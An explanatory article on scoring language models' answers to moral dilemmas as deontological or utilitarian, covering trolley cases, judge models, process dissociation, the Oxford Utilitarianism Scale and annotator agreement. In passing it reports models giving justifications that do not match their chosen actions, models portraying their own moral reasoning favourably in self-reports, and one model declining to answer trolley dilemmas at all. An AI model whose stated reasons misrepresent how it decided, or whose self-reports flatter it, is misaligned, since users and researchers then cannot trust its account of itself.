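# Measuring how deontological or utilitarian a free-text answer is: human annotation, language-model ratings, forced choice and answer probabilities

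## What is measured when a moral answer is scored

Deontology and utilitarianism are two of the main theories of what makes an act right or wrong. Researchers who study the moral behaviour of language models often sort the models' answers between them. They usually give a model a moral dilemma, collect its free-text answer and turn that answer into a number, which they use to support claims such as "this model is more utilitarian than that one". The number could reflect more than one property of the answer, and the meaning of the claim depends on which property it reflects.

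### The two theories and the trolley cases

Utilitarianism judges an act by the total welfare it produces. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories in which rightness depends only on outcomes. In the classic version, an act is right if and only if its total good for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than that of any other available act (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consequentialism*). Deontology judges an act by duties, rights or rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good. On the most familiar deontological views, some choices are wrong however good their effects (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007).

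Philosophers test these theories on sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) introduced the first trolley case. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men at work on the first and one man on the second. Foot assumed we would say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one man. She compared him with a magistrate who could stop a mob from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. That idea appals most people, although one person would again die instead of five. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to aid them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the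 magistrate would have to injure someone in order to aid others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander next to a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. Thomson thought he may still throw the switch, which kills one person. If so, killing one cannot be worse than letting five die. She then put the bystander on a footbridge over the track, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man into its path. Everybody she asked said that this would be wrong. On her account, turning the trolley redirects an existing threat by a means that infringes nobody's rights, while pushing the man off the bridge infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm.

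The footbridge case distinguishes utilitarian from deontological answers better than the lever case does. An act utilitarian, who applies the welfare test to each act, throws the lever and also pushes the man. A deontologist who follows Thomson may throw the lever but won't push the man. "I would throw the lever" is therefore weak evidence of utilitarianism. The two verdicts together are more informative than either alone.

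Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put both cases to eight commercial models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Seven endorsed throwing the lever, and six of those seven rejected the push. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed both acts because the numbers were the same. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case, even when pressed, so there was no verdict to score. The models gave reasons from both theories, and sometimes a single model used both. For example, DeepSeek V3.1 endorsed throwing the lever because it would save more people, but rejected the push because direct killing is impermissible. It would look utilitarian or deontological depending on which of the two answers was scored.

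### One answer, two classifications

A made-up answer to the footbridge case might read, "I would not push him. If people could be sacrificed whenever the numbers favoured it, no one could feel safe." The verdict (the act an answer endorses) is deontological, but the rationale (the reason given for the verdict) appeals to consequences. The answer mentions no right of the man on the bridge and no duty not to kill him.

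This reasoning is coherent. Rule utilitarians apply the welfare test to rules instead of single acts, and ask which rule would do the most good if people accepted it. They often discuss a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy man for his organs. If a rule allowed this, doctors would misjudge when the killing was worth it, and patients, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the argument, would fear for themselves and stay away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* adds that people would no longer let doctors anaesthetise them. The rule would lower total welfare, so rule utilitarians reach the deontologist's verdict, that the surgeon must not operate, on utilitarian grounds. The constructed answer applies the same argument to the footbridge case. The argument is probably weaker there, since people need doctors much more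 than they need to trust strangers on bridges, but a scorer has to classify the reason whether or not it is a good one.

A reader could still interpret the rationale as deontological. "Sacrificed" is a loaded word, and Kant, the most famous deontologist, also asked what would follow if everyone acted on the same principle. This reading is a little strained, because the sentence ultimately appeals to how safe people feel, which is a matter of welfare, but two careful readers could disagree about it.

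A stated reason can also fail to reveal the theory behind it. Most consequentialists use total welfare as the standard for whether an act is right, but don't recommend that people calculate it when they decide what to do. Many think people do better by following rules or their moral intuitions, because they calculate badly. So someone who says only "killing him would be wrong" could still be a utilitarian who relies on that rule or intuition because doing so tends to increase welfare.

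### Verdict, reason and disposition

A score may describe an answer's verdict, its rationales, or a disposition of the model, meaning a tendency to answer in one way across wordings, cases and occasions. Verdicts and rationales do not always match, in experiments as well as in philosophers' examples.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of measuring verdicts and reasons separately. In its 640 dilemmas, a self-driving car has lost its brakes, and the tested model must choose which of two groups to save and explain why. For the verdicts, the researchers computed a utility score, from 0 for a model that always saves the smaller group to 1 for a model that always saves the larger. For the reasons, they had a second language model, the judge, label the tested model's answers with rationales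 from a list of 16, half of them consequentialist and half deontological. They then subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share.

Then they varied whether models reasoned before deciding or explained their decision afterwards. The utility score averaged 0.79 when models reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. The balance of reasons moved the other way, at 0.05 when models reasoned first and 0.23 when they decided first. Reasoning first therefore appears to make models more utilitarian if only verdicts are scored, but less utilitarian if only reasons are. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the utility score covers only dilemmas with groups of unequal size, while the balance of reasons covers all of them. But both shifts appear in each of the four kinds of dilemma the researchers built, which contrasted people by age, gender, social status or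 fitness.

A written reason may also have little to do with the choice beside it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) covers 13 models and uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment up to universal principles. Regardless of size or prompting, the models overwhelmingly wrote in the language of the top two stages, and some gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism", a manner of speaking picked up in training, though it infers the link to training from correlations. Kohlberg's stages do not measure the contrast between duty and welfare, but the same caution applies there. A rationale is a property of a text and at best indirect evidence of how the model reached its verdict. Neuman and colleagues likewise treat their own categories of rationale as considerations that appear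 in the text, not as hidden psychological causes.

Some researchers separate the reasoning from the final verdict in their instructions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a judge reads a model's reasoning about a personal conflict and decides whether it commits to a verdict in the first third of the analysis. The final verdict is in a separate field, but the judge knows it while reading, which could bias the label. The rubric of *MoReBench* (2025) measures the quality of reasoning. Its criteria include whether an answer identifies the key moral considerations, notes where they conflict and avoids unwarranted assumptions. Well-reasoned deontological and utilitarian answers could both meet these criteria.

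A single answer is not enough evidence of a disposition. Language models usually choose each word by weighted random sampling, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and companies change the system behind a product name without notice. For such reasons, Neuman and colleagues make no claim about stable model "personalities". They recommend repeating identical prompts in fresh conversations to see whether the answer recurs, then changing one morally relevant feature at a time to see whether the answer changes too. By that standard, "this model is deontological" is a claim about a pattern over many answers, and the constructed answer alone could not support it under either classification.

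### Who produces the number

Free-text answers are harder to score than multiple-choice ones, but researchers study them because people talk to models in open conversation, without a list of options. Neuman and colleagues point out that models already advise users and explain social conflicts. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of 45 datasets by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, cites evidence that such advice can influence what users decide. Someone who brings a real dilemma to a chatbot gets hedges and reasons along with the verdict, and the reasons may be what persuades them. A forced choice leaves out the hedges and reasons. Samway and colleagues used forced choice in their experiment, but they warn that open-ended questions may bring out different patterns of moral reasoning.

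To score a free-text answer, a person or a language model must convert it into a number. Researchers do this in several ways, and they also have methods that don't use free text.

| Method | Who or what produces the number | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Human readers | The model's written answer | A rating or label from each reader |
| Judge rating | A second language model | The written answer and a scale | A score on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 7 |
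| Judge labelling or comparison | A second language model | One answer and a list of labels, or two answers side by side | The share of each label, or how often one answer beats another |
| Forced choice | The tested model | A dilemma with fixed options | How often the model picks each option |
| Answer probabilities | The tested model | A dilemma and its possible answers | The probability the model gives to each answer |

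Human annotators and language-model judges score an existing text that contains both a verdict and a rationale. Unless the instructions specify which to score, each rater will decide individually. A forced choice yields only a verdict unless the researcher also asks for an explanation, and the wording of the options can change which one is picked. Answer probabilities also show how close the choice was. With any of these methods, researchers need many measurements under varied conditions to describe a disposition.

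Papers on language models now use the word "Likert" for two different procedures, which causes confusion. The term comes from the psychologist Rensis Likert, who had people mark on questionnaires how far they agreed with a statement. In one procedure, a judge reads an answer and rates it, say from 1 for wholly deontological to 7 for wholly utilitarian. In the other, the tested model itself reports from 1 to 7 how strongly it agrees with a statement such as "It is right to harm one person in order to save several." The judge's rating describes a text that another model wrote, while the tested model's rating is itself the moral answer and involves no interpretation of prose.

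The two procedures also go wrong in different ways. A judge can misread an answer, while a self-report can make a model look better than it is. Neuman and colleagues give a possible example of the second problem. They asked each of their eight models to estimate how its own difficult moral decisions divide among Kohlberg's six stages. The models placed most of their decisions in the top two stages, but spread human reasoning more broadly over all six. The researchers took this as a finding about how models portray themselves, not as evidence of superior moral development.

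### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Validity is how far a score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. If someone steps on a bathroom scale five times in a minute and it reads 70 kilograms each time, the scale is reliable. The reading is still not a valid measure of his fitness, because weight is a poor measure of fitness. A scale that jumps between 60 and 80 kilograms is too unreliable to measure either weight or fitness. A measure must therefore be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone does not make it valid.

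Suppose a judge rates the constructed answer 2, near the deontological end, on all of a hundred runs, and three human readers also give it a 2. These ratings agree completely, so they are highly reliable. The 2 is defensible if the study measures verdicts, but if it measures reasons, all the ratings are wrong, including the human ones. Agreement among raters doesn't show whether the score is right. To determine that, researchers need to state what the score is meant to measure and define the theories clearly enough to apply.

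Such definitions are often missing. Clausen and colleagues checked whether each dataset's creators had defined the moral theory they relied on, counting anything beyond the theory's name as a definition. Nine of the 45 datasets only named a theory, and eight more specified no theoretical basis. Users of those 17 datasets cannot tell whether a score is valid, because it is unclear what the score should reflect. Rating answers on a single scale from deontological to utilitarian also requires assuming that the two theories are opposite ends of one dimension.

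## Whether deontology and utilitarianism form one scale

On a scale from 1 (deontological) to 7 (utilitarian), a score closer to one theory is always further from the other. This suits answers that argue purely from duty or purely from welfare, but most problems arise with answers in the middle of the scale.

### What a 4 can mean

Answers to the footbridge case can score 4 for different reasons. The scores below are invented, but a sensible rater could give all of them. The last two columns use separate scales from 1 (the answer doesn't use this kind of reason) to 7 (it relies on it heavily).

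| Answer | One scale | Deontological reasons | Utilitarian reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the man's right to life against the five deaths and finds both weighty | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Remarks only that a brave person would jump himself | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Declines to discuss the case | 4 | no score | no score |
| Gives a reason that the rater can't place in either theory | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Two scales distinguish an answer that weighs both considerations from one that mentions neither. They help less with refusals and with raters who can't tell how to score an answer. A refusal needs its own code, because rating it 1 on both scales would group it with the remark about bravery. Raters also need a way to record that they can't tell, because a confused rater will give a 4 on both scales as readily as on a single scale.

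A researcher who has both ratings can combine them into a single score. If u is the utilitarian rating and d the deontological rating, 4 + (u − d)/2 gives a score from 1 to 7, assuming that all the steps on a scale are equal. Ratings of 6 and 6 give a 4, and so do ratings of 1 and 1. Researchers who collect only the single score can't recover the two ratings, so they can't tell these cases apart. A model can also have a mean score of 4 without ever giving a balanced answer, if it scores 1 on half its answers and 7 on the other half.

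### Process dissociation

None of this would matter much if a stronger deontological tendency always meant a weaker utilitarian one, as some research on people has assumed. Côté and colleagues, for example, argued that upper-class people are less empathic, that this weakens their deontological tendency, and that they therefore make more utilitarian judgments. *Social class and moral judgment* (2024) points out that the last step follows only if the two tendencies are opposite ends of one scale. Someone who doesn't much mind hurting one person to save five may not care much about the five either.

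Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, estimated the two tendencies separately. They used process dissociation, a technique from memory research that requires two versions of every dilemma. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, describe one pair. In the first version, a driver is going too fast to brake when a mother carrying a child falls in front of the car. The driver could swerve, but only into an old lady. The theories conflict here because swerving harms someone but leads to the better outcome. In the second version, a group of children stands where the old lady was. Swerving would now harm people and make the outcome worse, so both theories reject it. Conway and Gawronski's participants judged ten dilemmas of each kind.

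The calculation starts from a simple picture of how a verdict comes about. With probability U, concern for the outcome settles it. If that doesn't happen, then with probability D an aversion to causing harm settles it, and the person rejects the act. If neither happens, the person accepts the act. The expected rates of rejecting harm are then:

- where both theories reject the harm: U + (1 − U)D
- where the theories conflict: (1 − U)D

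Subtracting the conflict rate from the other rate leaves U. Dividing the conflict rate by (1 − U) gives D.

Suppose two language models, A and B, each give 100 verdicts on each kind of dilemma. Model A rejects the harm 90 times where the theories agree and 60 times where they conflict, so its U is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and its D is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. Model B rejects the harm 65 times where the theories agree and 60 times where they conflict, so its U is 0.05 and its D is 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. An ordinary trolley study uses only conflict cases, so it would not distinguish the two models. Where the theories agree, however, B accepts 35 harmful acts that also make the outcome worse, while A accepts only 10. Model A has both the stronger deontological inclination and the stronger utilitarian one, but these favor opposite verdicts in the conflict cases, so A rejects the harm there only as often as B does.

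The same thing happens with people. Conway's thesis, *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, reports that U and D both predicted moral identity, which is roughly how much being a moral person matters to someone's view of themselves, although this relation did not show up in plain verdicts.

If U and D were two ends of one scale, their correlation across people would be close to −1. Conway and Gawronski found a weak positive correlation of 0.28 in one study and no significant correlation in two others. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) re-analysed 40 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.10. Experiments can also change one inclination without changing the other. When Conway and Gawronski gave people a distracting mental task, U fell and D didn't change, and when they tried to increase people's empathy, D rose and U didn't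 change.

Other experiments fit the single scale better. Ludwig and colleagues found that people had a higher D and a lower U when the harm was a means to the good outcome than when it was a side effect. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued from either deontological or utilitarian principles. In the first study, with 124 people, each chatbot raised only the matching inclination. In the second, with 274, the deontological chatbot raised D and lowered U, while the utilitarian one again raised only U. So one inclination can change without the other, but the two are not fully independent.

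The method cannot score a single free-text answer from a language model, because it uses only verdicts and needs many of them. A perfectly consistent utilitarian has a U of 1, which leaves D undefined because its formula then divides zero by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five people for this reason. A model that rejects every harmful act gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, even if it writes at length about the number of lives at stake. D is also harder to interpret than U. According to Ludwig and colleagues, D partly reflects an emotional aversion to harmful acts, but can also reflect explicit thought about moral principles.

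### The pull of doing nothing

In dilemmas like these, the harm comes from acting, so someone who simply prefers to do nothing will look deontological. Gawronski and other colleagues tried to fix this with the CNI model. C is the probability that someone judges by the consequences. N is the probability that they judge by a moral norm when they don't judge by the consequences, and I is the probability that they choose inaction when they judge by neither.

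Estimating three quantities requires more kinds of dilemma than the standard one, in which a norm forbids an action that would make things better. Researchers add a reversed version, in which a norm calls for an action that would make things worse, and two versions in which the norm and the consequences favor the same choice. The footbridge dilemma can be adapted to illustrate all four.

| Situation | Norm favours | Consequences favour | Probability of doing nothing |
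|---|---|---|---|
| You could push the man, which would save five | inaction | action | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |
| You could push the man, which would save nobody | inaction | inaction | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |
| A stranger is about to push him and save five; you could stop the stranger | action | inaction | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I |
| A stranger is about to push him and save nobody; you could stop the stranger | action | action | (1 − C)(1 − N)I |

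Process dissociation uses the kinds of case in the top two rows. Comparing the formulas shows that C corresponds to U, and that D equals N + (1 − N)I. So D combines respect for norms with a preference for inaction. Model A's D of 0.86 could come from an N of 0.72 and an I of 0.50, or from an N of 0.30 and an I of 0.80. With the second pair of values, most of what looked like deontology would be reluctance to act. This could be true of language models, since companies train them to be cautious about helping with harm.

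In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin grant that separating the three factors has merit in principle, but argue that the design, with its extra dilemmas, creates several problems in practice. The table shows one difficulty. If Foot was right that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid, the norm against pushing the man is stronger than the norm requiring a bystander to protect him. A deontologist could then refuse both to push and to intervene, and the CNI model would count part of that as a preference for inaction.

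### Two parts of utilitarianism

So far utilitarianism has meant favouring the larger number when someone has to be harmed. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, argue that this leaves out the more important half of the theory. Utilitarians also hold that everyone's welfare counts equally, which can require large sacrifices for strangers. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which the paper introduces, has a part for each half. People rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7:

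- Five statements measure impartial beneficence. One holds that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, another that keeping spare money is wrong when it could do a lot of good elsewhere.
- Four measure acceptance of instrumental harm. One would permit torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

The researchers began with 94 statements, which 11 philosophers reviewed, and then tested 77 of them on 960 people. They checked how well different groupings of statements explained the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 was their minimum. The two-part scale scored 0.967. When they treated the 15 statements left at an earlier stage as measures of one thing, the score was 0.287. The two parts, acceptance of harm and beneficence, had a correlation of only 0.04 in that sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people. They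 were also associated with different traits, acceptance of harm with mild psychopathic tendencies and beneficence with empathic concern.

This split differs from the one in process dissociation, where U measures how far someone favours the better outcome in an emergency. Kahane and colleagues point out that sacrificing one stranger to save five involves no self-sacrifice and doesn't show that someone cares as much about strangers as about family.

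*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave the nine statements to 15 language models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The answers are self-reports, with no judge involved. Each model rated each statement ten times under each of six wordings of the instructions, giving 540 answers per model. Some wordings reversed the scale, so that 7 meant strong disagreement. A model that printed 7 every time would therefore average 4, which is another way to score in the middle without holding a middling view. Partly to avoid such cases, the researchers discarded 5 of their 30 measurements because the answers varied too much, though they set the cut-off by eye.

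The table gives the average for each part. The last column, calculated here from the other two, is the average over all nine statements.

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (0613) | 4.78 | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 3.64 | 2.04 | 2.93 |
| Falcon 40B | discarded | discarded | – |
| Falcon 7B | 5.84 | discarded | – |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 | 4.49 |
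| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 | 3.97 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 | 2.43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 | 3.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | discarded | – |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 | 4.53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 | 3.28 |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 | discarded | – |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 | 4.64 |
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.50 |

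Of the 11 models with a usable score for accepting instrumental harm, 10 scored lower than ordinary people. Of the 14 with a usable score for endorsing beneficence, 11 scored higher than ordinary people. The exceptions were GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus. Marraffini and colleagues report that larger models generally came closer to ordinary people on beneficence. To test whether nine statements were too few, they had GPT-4 write more, kept 90 after three experts reviewed them, and got similar results from nine of the models.

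ChatGPT and Gemini Pro 1.0 had almost the same overall average, at the midpoint, but Gemini scored a point higher on beneficence and well over a point lower on harm. A researcher who had only the overall score would call them equally utilitarian, and one who had only trolley cases would probably call Gemini more deontological. Both would miss that Gemini strongly endorsed helping strangers.

### Does endorsing the sacrifice make an answer utilitarian?

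Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that even a well-designed sacrificial dilemma reveals little about utilitarianism. Ordinary morality already includes a duty to help others, gives weight to the number of people affected, and allows most of its rules to be overridden in an emergency. Someone who would kill one person to save five may think only that the rule against killing is outweighed in this case. They may still accept that rule and hold strict rules about lying or fairness. Most participants in these studies give different verdicts in different cases, which would be odd if they had rejected the rule altogether.

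A real utilitarian would go much further and sacrifice one person to save two, or fifty to save fifty-one. Kahane doubts that more than a handful of people would agree. A utilitarian would also regard the sacrifice as a duty, whereas many studies measure only whether people find it acceptable, and would give his own family no special weight. Kahane, Everett and colleagues examined this impartiality in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. They compared people's verdicts with measures such as their willingness to give money to people in poor countries, and found either no relation or a negative one.

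Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, replied that by "utilitarian" they had only ever meant that a judgment favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. In their new data, philosophers who identified as utilitarian or consequentialist were especially likely to endorse the sacrifice. Among ordinary people, antisocial traits predicted a lower D but not a higher U, so people with these traits were less averse to harm but no more concerned with good outcomes.

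The definition settles part of the dispute, since researchers may use "utilitarian" in the thin sense as long as readers know it. But it doesn't show that people who endorse sacrifices have the impartial concern that Kahane finds missing. The evidence on that is less one-sided than it first looked, because in the paper on the Oxford scale, people who scored higher on beneficence were somewhat more willing to endorse sacrifices (a correlation of 0.21). Kahane and colleagues call this result puzzling and suggest that it may have arisen because they asked what someone else should do, while earlier dilemmas asked "should you". Both sides agree that a layperson's philosophy can't be inferred from their verdicts, an inference that Conway calls a non sequitur in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*.

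A free-text answer gives a rater more information than a bare verdict. "You must push him" is a stronger statement than "Pushing him would be acceptable", and an act utilitarian would make only the stronger one. A rater who gives both answers a 7 loses this distinction. Researchers can also ask the tested model whether it would still kill one person to save two.

### Rules that serve welfare and duties that give way

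Rule utilitarians cause a different problem, because they defend rules for their consequences. The constructed answer refuses to push the man because no one could feel safe otherwise. Its verdict belongs near 1, but its reason probably belongs at 5 or 6. A hurried rater who sees talk of rules may give the reason a low score too.

To distinguish a rule utilitarian from a deontologist, raters can ask whether the respondent would replace the rule with one that left people better off overall. A rule utilitarian would, but a deontologist who believes the man has a right to his life would not. Asking whether the respondent would keep the rule when breaking it would do more good doesn't help, because a rule utilitarian might keep it too. Many answers are too short to show whether the respondent would replace the rule, which is another reason to let raters record that they can't tell.

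Kahane and colleagues asked moral philosophers to place themselves on a 10-point scale. The instructions put pure act utilitarians at the top and rule utilitarians somewhat lower. Pluralist deontologists, who recognise several duties that can outweigh one another, came near the bottom, and absolutist Kantians at the very bottom. This is a coherent single scale, but it measures closeness to act utilitarianism. Egoists and some virtue ethicists are also far from that theory, so relabelling the low end "deontological" would change what the scale measures.

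Many deontologists also count consequences. They think a rule against harming the innocent holds until the consequences of following it are bad enough, and they disagree about how bad. Suppose one deontologist would push the man to save at least four people, and another only to save at least a thousand. In the usual case, with five people on the track, the first pushes, as an act utilitarian would, and the second refuses. To tell the first deontologist from the act utilitarian, we have to vary the number of people. With two on the track, the act utilitarian pushes and both deontologists refuse.

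### When one scale is enough

A single score loses less information when the people or models being compared hold their views as whole theories. Kahane and colleagues also gave their nine statements to 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy. In that group, scores on the two parts correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.14 among ordinary people, and the overall score correlated at 0.76 with how utilitarian the philosophers considered themselves. A single score should also lose less information for texts that a model wrote under instructions to argue from one theory. For instance, one rating per answer would probably be enough to check whether the two chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiments kept to their principles.

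One scale is also defensible for a narrow question, such as which kind of reason carries more weight in answers to cases where the theories conflict. The score then describes the balance between the two kinds of reason, not how much of either an answer contains. A 4 should mean only "evenly balanced", with separate codes for refusals, answers that use neither kind of reason and answers the rater can't place. Researchers should also publish how many answers received each score, because an average of 4 can hide a split between 1s and 7s.

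Raters can test with little effort whether a single scale is enough by scoring a sample of answers on separate deontology and utilitarianism scales. If the correlation between the two ratings is close to −1, using a single scale saves effort and loses little information. The studies of people give no reason to expect such a correlation, and it still has to be checked for any given set of models.

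## Human annotators and the size of their samples

The most direct way to score a free-text answer is to have people read it. Researchers also check language-model judges against human ratings, so flawed human ratings can mislead them about the judge as well. Samway and colleagues collected 425,600 answers averaging 136 words, which would take about 3,900 hours to read at 250 words a minute. People can therefore rate only a small sample. The sample's usefulness depends on the procedure, who the readers are, and how many answers and readers there are.

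### From instructions to a final score

Researchers first have to tell annotators whether to score an answer's verdict or its reasons. If they want the reasons scored, they could write, "Ignore what the answer recommends. How far do its reasons appeal to duties, rights or rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good?" Researchers usually put such instructions in a codebook, along with definitions, sample answers for each score and rulings on difficult cases. One ruling might be that an appeal to a rule counts as utilitarian if the answer justifies the rule by its effects on welfare.

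Readers then practise on answers from outside the sample. Where they disagree, the researchers find out why and revise the codebook. The reported agreement should exclude the practice answers, because the readers have already discussed them.

During the real rating, readers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, how a judge or another reader scored it, or what result the researchers expect. A reader who thinks of a company's models as cautious may find duties in their answers that he would overlook in other models' answers. Readers should also work alone. Two people who rate together will agree more, partly because one has persuaded the other. For the same reason, researchers should calculate agreement before readers discuss their differences, even if the discussion settles the final scores.

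The last step is to combine the ratings, usually by taking the majority for labels and the mean or median for points on a scale. If three readers rate an answer 1, 6 and 6, the mean is 4.3, a score none of them gave. The median is 6, which doesn't show that one reader disagreed. Publishing the individual ratings as well helps make such disagreement visible.

Wheeler and Laham (2016), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Morality*, distinguished deontological, consequentialist and emotive justifications. Participants chose among ready-made justifications in one study and wrote their own in another. The emotive category would suit an answer such as "The thought of pushing him horrifies me", which mentions neither a duty nor anyone's welfare. Without that category, many readers would probably call the answer deontological because it opposes pushing him.

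### Lay readers, philosophers and students

Lay readers resemble the people who ask chatbots for advice, so they are a good choice for judging how an answer comes across. But most don't know the word "deontological". Given a short definition, they can probably recognise a plain appeal to rights or to the number of lives saved, but many would miss that a defence of a rule can be utilitarian.

Philosophers are much less likely to miss this, but they are scarce and expensive, and they may read a full argument into a sentence that only hints at one. Machine-learning students are easy for AI researchers to recruit, and they understand labelling tasks. But they may never have studied ethics, and students from the researchers' own laboratory may know which result their colleagues hope for.

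The best choice of annotators depends on the claim. Lay readers' scores can support the claim that users will find an answer utilitarian. To show that an answer contains a rule-utilitarian argument, researchers need readers who can recognise one. If a philosopher is available for only a few hours, the philosopher could write the codebook and score part of the sample. Researchers could then check whether trained lay readers give those answers the same scores.

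### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which two readers give the same label. This can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two readers each call 90 of 100 answers deontological and 10 utilitarian. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

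Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two readers agree on 86 of the 100 answers and chance agreement is 0.82, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22. If each reader had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 86 agreements would give a kappa of 0.72. One label is likely to dominate samples in this field, since most of the models that Neuman and colleagues tested refused to push the man. Researchers should therefore report both kappa and how often the readers used each label.

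Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers, while Krippendorff's alpha allows any number and can handle missing ratings, which matters if readers may answer "can't tell". Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, researchers can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones, for example by squaring the differences. If the squared difference averages 1 between readers' scores for the same answer and 5 between randomly paired scores, alpha is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

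Two readers' scores can correlate perfectly without ever agreeing, as when one reader always scores two points higher than the other. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites an example from practice, in which Grizzard and colleagues looked beyond correlation and found weak agreement between models' and people's moral judgments.

### Approving a label or choosing one

Agreement figures also depend on the task annotators are given. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), three language models labelled the actions in moral dilemmas with the value each action served, such as care, fairness or loyalty. Twelve graduate students then checked the labels on 120 dilemmas, with three students per dilemma. They saw each action with its label and answered yes or no. The average agreement rate was 80.3% for labels from one theory of values and 83.5% for labels from another.

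Students may approve a label that they would not have chosen themselves. In one example from their screen, a village doctor forcibly isolates a contagious patient to protect the community, and the label is "care". A student who would have chosen "authority" might still accept "care". The students were instructed to judge whether the value was the most appropriate of the six, but the text on the buttons referred only to whether the action aligned with it. Suppose a machine's label matches a student's first choice for 60 of 100 actions and is an acceptable second choice for another 20. The student would approve 80 labels but would have chosen only 60 of them. Seeing the label first may also make it seem more natural.

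In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 229 short descriptions of acts, such as "A person who gave a homeless person an extra sandwich that they had," without seeing the existing labels. Following written rubrics, each annotator chose which of five moral concerns an act mainly involved and rated how good or bad it was from −2 to +2. Annotators could flag an act as ambiguous but still had to give their best label. The researchers then used the majority choice of concern and the median rating.

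| | Moral concern | Level from −2 to +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) | 0.895 (0.857 to 0.931) | 0.948 (0.924 to 0.966) |
| How often two annotators gave the same label | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| Original labels that matched the combined human label | 198 of 229 | 207 of 229 |
| Acts that at least one annotator flagged as ambiguous | 15 | 33 |

Annotators gave identical labels more often for the concern than for the level, but alpha is higher for the level because alpha for an ordered scale counts near misses as partial agreement. The two alphas therefore aren't directly comparable.

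A language model had assigned the original levels, so the 207 matches show how often machine labels agreed with human ones. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the mismatches affected their main result, that models rank a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues. The result held in all ten models with the human labels. Researchers who use a language-model judge to score moral answers could run the same check on the part of their data that people have labelled.

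This is the better design, but its high agreement may not carry over to free-text answers. A sentence about a sandwich is much easier to classify than a paragraph that weighs several reasons. Neither study asked its readers to tell deontological reasons from utilitarian ones.

### Two students and eight shared answers

Samway and colleagues' human check comes closer to that task. Their judge labelled each answer with rationales from a list, and two machine-learning graduate students did the same without knowing which model had written an answer. One student labelled 64 answers, and the other labelled eight of those 64.

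The researchers compared the judge's labels with the students' using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's labels that the students also gave, and recall is the share of the students' labels that the judge also gave. F1, which combines the two, is high only if both are high.

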